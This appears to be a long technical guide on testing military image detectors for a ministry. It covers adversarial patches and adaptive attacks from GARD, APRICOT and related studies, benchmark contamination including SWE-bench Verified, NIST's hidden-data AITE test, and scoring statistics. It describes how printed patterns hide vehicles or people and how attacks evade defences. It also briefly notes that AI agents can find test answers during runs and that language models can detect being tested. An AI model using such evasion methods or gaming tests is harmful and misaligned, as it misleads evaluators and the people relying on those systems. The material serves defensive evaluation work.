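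Armory's *Scenarios* describes a threat model for each test. The overhead-imagery scenario uses RESISC-45, a public dataset with 700 images for each of 45 kinds of scene. The system classifies the images in real time, with little or no attention from a human operator. The attacker wants either to stop the system from classifying an image correctly or to draw attention to an unimportant place. The attacker prepares one pattern in advance and uses it on every image. The pattern can be a faint change to the whole image or a patch covering up to a quarter of it. The baseline defence compresses each image as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail.

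| Test | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93% | 92% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 6% | 40% |
| Patch | 23% | 21% |

Compression recovered some accuracy against the faint pattern but none against the patch. The 40 percent figure overstates the protection, because the testers made the patterns against the undefended model and did not try to make them survive compression. The attacks also poorly represent the attacker the ministry faces, who can put a pattern on a truck but cannot alter every pixel of the drone's picture or cover a quarter of it.

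DARPA planned to judge defences by two ratios:

> success rate of the defence = (M − P) / (N − P)
>
> improvement over the baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the accuracy with no attack. Under attack, the accuracy is P without a defence, B with the baseline defence and M with the new one. Against the faint pattern, JPEG compression has a success rate of (40 − 6) / (93 − 6) = 0.39, which would have met DARPA's first-phase target of 0.3 for images. The final target was 0.95, or about 89 percent accuracy in this scenario.

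The second ratio is less useful. Its final target for images was 3, so a new defence would have needed an accuracy of 108 percent (6 + 3 × 34) with JPEG compression as the baseline. Against the patch, the baseline did slightly worse than no defence, so B − P is negative and any real improvement would get a negative score. Evaluators can avoid these problems by reporting the accuracies directly. DARPA's summary of the programme, *GARD*, lists the resulting tools but gives no scores against the targets.

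In Armory's satellite-imagery scenario for object detection, the detector's measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. With patches of 100 by 100 pixels, one attack cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.284 to 0.076, while another cut it only to 0.173. An evaluator who ran only the second attack would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

### Printed patches in APRICOT

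In most early research, attacks changed the pixels of stored images. To test attacks that are printed and then photographed, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, made 60 patches, each intended to make a detector report an object that was not there. They made a round and a square patch for each combination of ten objects, such as an apple or a person, and three detectors. They designed the patches to work at many sizes and angles, and printed them 10 inches across.

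In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches with their phones, in public places indoors and outdoors. The researchers also inserted the same patches digitally into other images. These are the results for each detector on the patches designed against it:

| Detector | Saw the intended object, digital | Saw the intended object, photographed | Saw any object, digital | Saw any object, photographed |
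|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The patches did much worse when printed and photographed, probably in part because they were smaller. The digital patches took up 5 to 25 percent of the image, while the photographed ones generally took up about 2 percent. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, those aimed at Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 7 percent of digital images and 15 percent of photographs. The rate at which they produced an object of any kind still fell from 80 percent in digital images to 41 percent in photographs.

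The figures for "any object" may also overstate the attack's effectiveness. The detectors often reported kites and doughnuts, depending on the shape of the patch, and a harmless disc in bright colours might have had a similar effect. The researchers did not photograph plain discs for comparison.

Braunegg and colleagues did use a control when they trained a separate model to spot the patches. The best version, trained on artificial attack patches, reached an average precision of 94.3 percent on the photographs. The control, trained on patches of random noise, reached 93.6 percent, so shape, colour and texture were apparently enough to detect the patches. They warned that an attacker could evade such a model with patches closer to the colours of natural scenes.

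### The test dummies and the end of GARD

GARD also published a set of defences from Google Research that were known to be broken. Each of these "test dummies" represents a common idea for a defence. DARPA included them because researchers often believed that a defence would work against many attacks, then found that a small change to the attack defeated it. Researchers could learn to recognise the same mistakes in their own work by breaking the dummies.

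Success on these exercises is weak evidence of skill at breaking real defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It broke 75 percent of the 24 dummy defences it was given, but only 13 percent of 51 defences taken from researchers' own code. Another agent broke fewer of the dummies (54 percent) and more of the real defences (21 percent). Today's models are far more capable and would probably score higher on both sets, but the change in the agents' ranking is a reason to test evaluators, human or AI, on realistic code.

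The programme's tools were still being maintained after it ended. The developers replaced the original Armory with a more flexible version, armory-library, which was still receiving changes in July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. The Linux Foundation's AI and data arm now maintains ART. IBM Research built HEART, a selection of ART's methods for Pentagon testers, and HEART's *DoD Tutorial* presents it as part of JATIC, the CDAO's collection of test software. Tools from the programme are therefore available for testing military systems, which the programme itself excluded.

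### Why defences fail against adaptive attacks

An attack that ignores the defence tests only whether the defence stops attackers who don't know about it. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which includes a detector for attacked images. Under an attack that ignored this detector, the defended model classified 39.6 percent of images correctly. When the researchers used a version of the attack that was also designed to evade the detector, accuracy fell to 27.2 percent. The defence still helped, since the undefended model's accuracy was 0.3 percent, but the first test considerably overstated how well it worked.

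When the researchers put ten times as much weight on avoiding the detector, accuracy rose again to 34.7 percent. The extra weight had probably made the attack too weak, because accuracy without the defence rose as well. Evaluators therefore need to try several settings and report the lowest accuracy, though a better attack might lower it further.

Some defences also block the attack's search without removing the weakness. Many attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient useless but leaves many harmful changes that a different search can find. AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks, catches many such cases, but *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking in a defence that had done well against it.

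*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Most of the patches hide people from a detector. Without a defence, the detectors had an average precision of 30.7 percent for people. SAC, a defence that finds patches and removes them, raised this to 60.9 percent, and a slower one called PAD raised it to 76.1 percent. These patches targeted only the detectors. When the researchers designed patches to target the defences as well, the new patches easily bypassed SAC, but PAD remained effective.

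Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance partly to its complexity, which makes useful gradients hard to calculate. This should worry a buyer, because the same resistance would also appear if PAD were only masking gradients, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might then succeed. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone that has to report vehicles as it flies past.

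The record of earlier defences supports this caution. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty published defences that were later found ineffective. A supplier's own adaptive test is better than none, but the ministry should have a separate team attack the defence and give that team a full description of how it works.

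Certified defences avoid this contest by proving that no attack within stated limits can succeed. How useful the proof is depends on those limits, which for patches include their number and size. In the same comparison, the two certified defences scored about 69 percent against a single patch on one detector, while the best uncertified ones scored about 87 percent. Those scores come from one attack, though, and only the certified defences offer any guarantee against other attacks.

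### From stored images to painted trucks

Digital attacks are easy to run and repeat, so evaluators can try thousands of patterns on the same images and design new ones for each defence. A set of photographs like APRICOT is less flexible, because its patches are fixed and target three particular detectors. Any other detector that they fail to fool may still be easy to fool with patches designed for it.

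A digital test cannot measure an attack's success rate in the field. A digital patch reaches the detector in exactly the colours the attacker chose, whereas the printer, the light, the distance and the lens can all degrade a printed one. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to 9 metres. The ministry's drones will be at least 200 metres away, although the attacker can use much larger patterns.

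Defences can also rank differently in digital and physical tests. PAD did well on stored images, but several other defences outperformed it in the physical test because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. Testing only on digital images with attacks would not show how often a defence removes what the operator is looking for, so evaluators should also run every defence on images without an attack.

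Testing an attack on single images also does not measure how well it would work over a whole flight. Suppose a pattern hides a truck in 90 percent of images. If the results for each image were independent, the truck would stay hidden through 20 images only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Consecutive images look alike, so the real figure would be higher, but testers cannot measure how much higher using stored images from separate flights.

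A failed digital attack can be more informative than a successful one. If a thorough adaptive search finds no digital pattern that hides a truck, an attacker limited to printing on the same surface will probably struggle too. This is less certain if the attacker can do things the digital test left out, such as changing the truck's outline. If the search does find a pattern, evaluators still need to print it and test whether it works on a real truck.

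Armory includes a compromise between the two. Its developers photographed green panels in 15 real scenes and recorded the lighting, so that software can draw any patch onto a panel as if someone had printed it. Evaluators can design a new attack for each defence without going outdoors again, though the software only simulates the printing and how the camera would capture the printed colours. One attack made the detector report the intended object 99 percent of the time, and another did so 56 percent of the time.

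The ministry could fix green panels to some of its vehicles during filming, covering up to a quarter of the visible surface, the limit in its threat model. The evaluators could then use a computer to search for damaging patterns, print the worst ones and photograph them on the same vehicles, before a red team tries its own ideas in a field exercise. They would also need photographs with plain panels, because covering a quarter of a truck may hide it whatever the pattern. Suppose the detector finds 180 of 200 vehicles with plain panels and 130 of 200 with printed patterns. Its 65 percent detection rate with the patterns is below the ministry's 70 percent threshold. Because it also missed 20 vehicles with plain panels, the patterns account for 50 of the 70 misses.

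## Keeping the test data unseen and up to date

The ministry's evaluators now have labelled images of vehicles, corrupted copies of those images and photographs of printed patterns. A supplier that obtained this data could train its detector on it and pass the test without getting better at finding vehicles in other images. Even without a leak, the test becomes less informative as suppliers tune their detectors to it and their scores bunch near the top.

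### How a test loses its value

Contamination raises a model's score on items it has already seen but not on new ones. Evaluators can look for it by recording new images in the same conditions and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. The new images may be harder, so evaluators also need a reference detector that has never trained on either set. Suppose a supplier's detector finds 93 percent of vehicles in the old images and 86 percent in the new ones, while the reference detector finds 88 and 87 percent. Harder images explain about one point of the supplier's seven-point drop, and the other six suggest contamination or tuning to the old images.

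A supplier can also tune its detector to a test without seeing the images if it learns the scores. Suppose it submits 20 versions, each of which would find 88 percent of vehicles in the field, and the test contains 400 vehicles. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.6 percentage points (√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400) ≈ 0.016). If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 91 percent on average and seem to meet the ministry's 90 percent threshold. Real versions miss many of the same vehicles, so the effect is smaller, but a supplier that uses each score to decide what to change next may gain more. Evaluators can look for scores that climb from one submission to the next while scores on new images stay flat. They can also limit the number of submissions and keep a final set on which they score each supplier only once.

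Saturation occurs when the best systems score so close together, near the highest level anyone has reached, that the test can't separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it on 60 benchmarks for language models:

> R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference
>
> saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top five models is small compared with the noise in their scores. They found saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and more often in older ones. That count depends heavily on how they calculated the noise. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test of n items as if it had only √n. If the best of five detectors scores 93 percent and the fifth 91 percent on 2,500 vehicles, the index is 0.87, which they call high. Using all 2,500 vehicles gives 0.001,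 which they call very low. When they recalculated the index using the full number of items, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order barely changed. The link with age is therefore probably more reliable than the count.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that private test data gave little protection against saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private. Even a secret test can saturate because the systems have improved. That is good news for a ministry that only wants to know whether detectors reach 90 percent, but choosing between those detectors will require harder images.

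Errors in the test items limit how high a system can score. Evaluators can start by reviewing the items where several strong systems give the same answer but the label differs. They should also review a random sample of the rest, because a wrong label sometimes marks a wrong answer as correct, and a search through the failures would miss it.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each comes from a fault that someone reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and automated tests check its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February.

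The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, with at least six engineers on each. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, although three experts had approved every problem before the 2024 release. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out.

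The flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the full set, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not review. A model that could neither guess nor remember the missing details would therefore score at most about 84 percent, so the leading models may have been close to the limit. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns, while another model rated how much they recalled. OpenAI then checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answers away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. One of OpenAI's models had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.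 This is convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points the contamination added to each model's score.

An AI agent can also find answers during the test. When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it blocks network access and deletes the later history of each project, because that history contains the repair a human made.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had found about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks to be broken. The top score had also risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct answers, a model without inside knowledge could hardly score above 70 percent. Some models may have remembered or guessed the missing details, or some broken tasks may have accepted bad answers.

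### Open, shared and sequestered data

Evaluators can publish their test data, share them under an agreement or sequester them. Developers never see sequestered data, and the evaluator runs the tests on its own machines.

| Arrangement | Scrutiny | Reproducibility | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can look for errors | Anyone can repeat the test | None |
| Sharing under agreement | Approved users can look for errors | Approved users can repeat the test | Depends on every user keeping to the terms |
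| Sequestered testing | Only the evaluator and its auditors see the items | Only the evaluator can repeat the test | Strongest, though each score reveals a little |

Open release made the faults in SWE-bench Verified easy to study, but also let the answers into training data. NIST also used a fairly open arrangement in its *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024), which provides a test dataset for a "self-reported leaderboard" of software that recognises activities in video. With self-reported results, a buyer has to trust that developers did not tune their software on the test videos.

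Agreements can keep images from the public and foreign governments, but they do not make a test blind. The companies that recorded tanks for Dstl on Salisbury Plain kept access to the recordings for training, so the MOD cannot use them for a blind test of those companies' detectors. Holding back a few frames would not help much, because the companies would still have pictures of the same vehicles in the same fields. The companies also chose the sensors, so a rival's detector might do worse because it was built for a different camera. For a fair blind test, the MOD would need new recordings from other sites, preferably made by a team with no detector to sell.

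A test can also be hidden from the public but known to the developer. EdgeRunner AI, for example, wrote the hidden question sets it used to test its own model.

Sequestered testing requires the supplier to hand over its model. If the supplier offers the model only through its own servers, the evaluator has to send every test image to those servers, and the supplier could keep the images. An agreement can forbid this, but secrecy then still depends on the supplier. Keeping the test data unseen also does not prevent a language model from detecting that it is being tested.

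### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

AITE, the common test that NIST launched in July 2026, keeps its test data hidden and is open to any organisation that accepts its rules. Data providers must contribute original datasets that no one else can access. In return, they learn how well leading models do their task without running an evaluation themselves. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and how much impact they are likely to have (NIST, 2026).

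A model provider's system has to work with NIST's interface, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive. NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information. But AITE is not yet ready for data from government operations, so the ministry could not count on AITE to take its drone images.

NIST posts every system's results with the name of the organisation that submitted it. In its *AITE Overview*, NIST also promises a summary report at least once a year. A supplier therefore can't enter in secret and publish only its good scores.

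The first three tests set these tasks:

- In the quantum test, a model looks at measurements of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. It estimates the probabilities that an image shows no dot, one dot or two.
- In the genomics test, it sees a picture of sequencing data from part of a genome and decides whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct.
- In the public-safety test, it gets three frames from a staged video, usually filmed from a distance, and decides whether they show an emergency or similar event.

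The public-safety test is the closest to the ministry's problem, though it asks about events instead of the positions of vehicles.

NIST started the evaluation period in August. NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one system that month, an unnamed open-source model from autumn 2025, and NIST appears to have published no results from outside developers since. Lower scores are better on all three tests:

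| Test | Items | Measure | Score (95% interval) | Score without looking at the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 or less, by always answering one-third for each option |
| Genome variants | 10,000 images | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50, by tossing a coin |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three frames | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1, by always answering no |

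The model did worse than an uninformed answer on the first two tests. NIST deliberately took the genome items from difficult regions, and the model is more than a year old. These results mainly show that the system for running and scoring models works. NIST warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

NIST plans four phases for AITE. In the current phase, it will add very few tests and models, to practise working with outside organisations. In the second, it will add more kinds of task and new ways to score them, and in the third, it will greatly increase the number of tests and models. In the last phase, AITE would keep growing as needs change. NIST has set no dates for these phases, because the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

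### Checking a test that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders cannot inspect secret test items, so they may have to accept a score based on wrong labels or an odd choice of images. This is a serious objection to secret tests, since even careful expert review left flaws in at least 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A supplier that fails a secret test also cannot easily show that the test was at fault.

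Evaluators can partly answer this objection by keeping the items secret and publishing everything else. NIST publishes a specification for each AITE test that describes the data, labelling and scoring, so readers can see that some labels were checked more than others. Four experts independently inspected the labelled quantum diagrams (NIST, 2026). For the latest genome data, NIST reports only a spot check by an expert, on top of earlier validation of the method (NIST, 2026). The public-safety specification mentions human annotators but no check of whether they agreed.

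A published formula also lets outsiders question the scoring. For the public-safety test, NIST (2026) sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 times that of a missed event and assumes that events occur in 1 percent of cases. This gives:

> cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

A single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score (1,980 / 3,000). If NIST used the formula as published, the model's score of 0.069 means it raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of events. The weights penalise false alarms more heavily than misses, which looks wrong for an emergency service, since it would usually rather check a harmless picture than miss a fire. Anyone who prefers different weights needs the false-alarm and miss rates, which NIST's results page does not give.

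Other US government testing is less open. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House finalised voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but that an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give a nonprofit key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit. Test items may need to stay secret, but that need is a weaker reason to withhold the testing method.

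The ministry could let independent auditors with security clearance examine its images. If they relabel 100 images chosen at random and find no errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the labels are wrong (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI points out that AI models can now inspect test items in much more depth than before, so they can help with the audit. The ministry should run the model on its own machines, because the audit could otherwise leak the images.

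The ministry could also publish a sample of the images, chosen at random so that it doesn't show only the best ones, and then remove them from the test. Once it retires a whole set, it could publish that too, or share it with suppliers if the images are sensitive. Outsiders could then check old scores, though perhaps years after the ministry bought the detector. To prove later that it has not altered the set, the ministry could publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files, before the first test.

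### Splitting the data and replacing them

Evaluators should divide images between development and testing by site, day and vehicle. If they instead assign individual video frames at random, with 80 percent for development and 20 percent for testing, about 96 percent of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the development data (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). At 25 frames per second, those neighbours are almost identical to the test frames. Shaya's ATRNet-STAR results showed how far accuracy can fall on scenes that were not in a network's training data.

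The ministry should decide on the split before the crews start recording. If the crews film every vehicle at every site on every day, and the evaluators later reserve a third of the vehicles, sites and days for testing, only 1 image in 27 will show a test vehicle at a test site on a test day. Another 8 in 27 will show a development vehicle at a development site on a development day. The other two-thirds will mix the groups, for example by showing a test vehicle at a development site, and the evaluators will have to leave them out of both sets. If the crews take the test vehicles only to the test sites, and only on the test days, the evaluators can use every image. Both groups still need every class of vehicle, terrain and light, or the split will introduce the confounding that the ministry has tried to avoid.

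The same recording season can supply several tests. With 15 sites, five on each terrain, the ministry could give suppliers six for development and divide the other nine into three test sets, each with one site per terrain. It would use one set each year and keep the others sealed. One site per terrain is a bare minimum, since one unusual site could distort the score. The sealed sets become outdated as opponents adopt new vehicles and camouflage, so the crews should add recent images to each set before its first use.

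When the ministry changes test sets, it should run a few reference detectors on both. If they find 88 percent of vehicles in the old set and 84 percent in the new one, a supplier's detector that also drops four points has probably not become worse. But the ministry should not automatically lower its 90 percent threshold to compensate, because the new images may be closer to what the drones will see in use.

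Each set also needs a version number that appears with every score. Epoch AI did this in February 2026, when it upgraded its software for running SWE-bench Verified. The upgrade improved scores significantly, so Epoch AI retested key models and removed the older results from its main graph. NIST plans to add harder AITE tasks as models improve, but none of its first three specifications includes a date for replacing the existing items.

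A yearly schedule should allow for earlier replacement. The ministry should retire a set immediately if its images leak. It should retire a set soon if an audit finds too many wrong labels, or if suppliers' scores on it keep rising while their scores on new images do not. It should also log who has handled the images and how often it has scored each supplier on them.

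## Scoring the results

When the ministry's evaluators run a detector on their sealed images, they get a list of vehicles found, vehicles missed and false alarms. They can turn the list into a percentage in seconds, but it is harder to work out how much the percentage could have varied by chance, which vehicles outside the test it applies to, and whether the detector fails in a condition that the percentage doesn't show.

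### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A score can describe performance on the items in a test or on the wider population of items they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

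Suppose a detector finds 170 of the 200 vehicles in a test. If its software gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, it will find the same 170 vehicles tomorrow. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 85 percent, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because another 200 vehicles would probably give a different score. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 tests. For a share p measured on n independent items, the interval is:

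> p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here that gives 85 percent plus or minus 4.9 points, or roughly 80 to 90 percent. A rival system that finds 164 of the same vehicles is worse on these images, but might not be worse on others. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, reports that some pairs of language models likewise differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

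Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so even their benchmark accuracy is uncertain until evaluators have run each question many times. Many evaluators use the formula above for either kind of accuracy. NIST points out that it is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is fixed in a benchmark. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) makes the same point and constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage for a fixed benchmark. With up to 128 runs per problem on real data, the guarantee made these intervals wider than the approximate ones from an existing method.

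Repeated runs also make an estimate of generalized accuracy more precise, but only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

> variance = (variation between questions + variation between runs / K) / n

K is the number of runs per question and n is the number of questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Adding questions reduces both the variance between questions and the variance between runs. The ministry's detector gives the same result on every run, so only testing it on more vehicles would reduce the variance.

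Despite its name, generalized accuracy applies only to items like those in the benchmark, and so does its confidence interval. If all the ministry's desert images come from one gravel plain, a two-point margin of error does not apply to images of sand dunes.

### What a mixed model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. A simple version is:

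> log [p / (1 − p)] = ability of the system + easiness of the question

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and the method assumes that the easiness values follow a bell curve centred on zero. A system with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance on an average question and a 50 percent chance on one with an easiness of −2. "Mixed" means that the formula combines fixed quantities with others that it treats as random draws, here the questions.

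Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three common benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from an ordinary average, often with narrower intervals. It needs more assumptions, though evaluators can check some of them against the data. With 22 models, the researchers had many answers from which to estimate each question's difficulty. A ministry comparing three detectors would have far fewer and would probably gain less from the GLMM.

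The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or the labels may be wrong even for people. A ministry that sorts its scenes into easy and hard by eye should therefore check the sorting against what detectors miss.

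A GLMM can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their results were more consistent for each question but varied more from question to question. Someone who uses a model to read tables could therefore learn which kinds of question not to give it. That would be harder with the logic task, where more of the errors appeared in some runs but not others.

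### Tests with no failures

The formula for the confidence interval breaks down when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the ministry flies its drone 300 times and the detector's software never crashes. With p = 0 the margin is also zero, as if 300 flights had proved that a crash is impossible. Evaluators can instead look for the highest crash rate that is still compatible with the result. If the software crashes on a share p of flights, the chance of 300 flights without a crash is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. They set this to 5 percent:

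> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 flights without a crash, the ministry can be 95 percent confident that the software crashes on less than about 1 percent of flights. A single crash would raise that upper bound to about 1.6 percent. For any test without failures, the upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that a disastrous mistake happens less than once in 10,000 uses, the ministry would need about 30,000 uses without one.

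The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the crews made ten flights on each of 30 days, and the software crashes only on very hot days, the ten flights on one day count as one trial. With 30 trials instead of 300, the upper bound is almost 10 percent.

### Frames from the same clip

Video creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the evaluators test a detector on 3,000 frames, each showing one vehicle, and it finds 90 percent of them. The frames come from 60 clips of 50 frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the detector's results on them are correlated. With a correlation ρ between frames of the same clip, and m frames per clip, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information is:

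> effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 frames carry about as much information as 118 independent frames (3,000 / 25.5). The margin of error on the 90 percent score grows from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points.

Making each of the 60 clips ten times as long would raise the effective number of frames only from 118 to 120. Filming 120 clips half as long would still produce 3,000 frames, but would raise the effective number to about 231. This is another reason to spend the recording budget on more vehicles, sites and days.

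Clustering also affects which detectors pass. A detector that truly finds 88 percent of vehicles would score at least 90 percent on about a quarter of tests with 60 such clips, but almost never on 3,000 independent frames. The ministry can guard against this by requiring 95 percent confidence that the true figure is above 90, but that takes a much larger test. A detector that truly finds 92 percent would need a test with about 1,300 independent vehicles to have an 80 percent chance of passing. In clips of 50 frames with the same correlation, that means more than 33,000 frames from about 665 clips. One frame from each of 1,300 separate encounters would also be enough.

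Evaluators do not have to guess the correlation. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that uses the scores themselves:

> clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error (the square root in the formula for the interval), s̄ is the average score, and the sum is over every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same cluster. If a detector tends to find all the vehicles in a clip or miss them all, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

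Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, calculated standard errors for its models' scores on three public tests, with and without a correction for clustering. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that repeats the same problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction is hard to predict, so evaluators should calculate it every time and report the number of clusters beside the number of items.

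Images from the same site also resemble each other, and each of the ministry's yearly test sets has only three sites, one on each terrain. The evaluators could cluster the standard error by site, but three clusters are too few to make it reliable. Until the ministry has tested at more sites, it should describe its intervals as valid only for places similar to those three.

### Comparing two systems

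Much of the uncertainty in a score comes from which items are in the test. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a variance of 0.040 between items and 0.004 between systems, from a mixed model of correct and incorrect answers. Evaluators can remove much of this uncertainty by giving two systems the same test and comparing their results item by item.

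Suppose detector A finds 900 of 1,000 independent vehicles and detector B finds 880. If evaluators treat the scores as separate tests, the difference is 2 points with a margin of error of 2.7, which is inconclusive. However, both detectors found the same 850 vehicles and missed the same 70, while A alone found 50 and B alone found 30. Evaluators can therefore score each vehicle 1 if only A found it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise, then calculate the standard error of the average score. This reduces the margin to about 1.7 points, so the evidence narrowly favours A.

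Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty because it needs no extra testing. But it does need results for each item, so a buyer who receives only total scores from two suppliers cannot make the comparison.

Published rankings often leave out uncertainty. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, gives every score a 95 percent interval and identifies the models it cannot distinguish from the leader. An agency could choose the cheapest of these instead of paying more for a lead that may be due to chance. *MÖVE* also counts how many neighbouring models have intervals that do not overlap. Detectors A and B would not meet this demanding standard, because their separate intervals run from about 88 to 92 percent and from 86 to 90. Overlapping intervals are therefore a poor reason to call two systems equal when a paired comparison is possible.

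### Reweighting and the worst condition

Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of vehicles in easy scenes and 60 percent in hard ones. If half the test scenes are easy, it averages 77.5 percent. If nine-tenths of the scenes in the field are easy, the evaluators can reweight the scores to match:

> 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

The detector now seems to meet the ministry's 90 percent threshold, but only if at least 86 percent of scenes in the field are easy. The ministry may not know the share that precisely. If it could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent, the average score could be anywhere from 88 to 93 percent. Reporting the break-even share of 86 percent, rather than only a single average, lets a commander compare it with the share of easy scenes expected in the next operation.

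Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If the test had 200 independent vehicles of each kind, the 91.5 percent average has a margin of 2.8 points even when the field share is known exactly. Most of that margin comes from the easy scenes because they carry most of the weight, so evaluators who care only about the average should test more of them. Evaluators who want to know how well the system handles hard scenes should test more of those instead, because the hard score of 60 percent has a margin of nearly 7 points.

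Reweighting does not help if an opponent can choose the hard condition, for example by parking every truck under trees. The ministry should therefore publish the score for each condition next to the average, give the number of vehicles and the interval for each score, and mark the worst condition. The ministry fixed the conditions before the test, so nobody can redraw them to hide a bad result.

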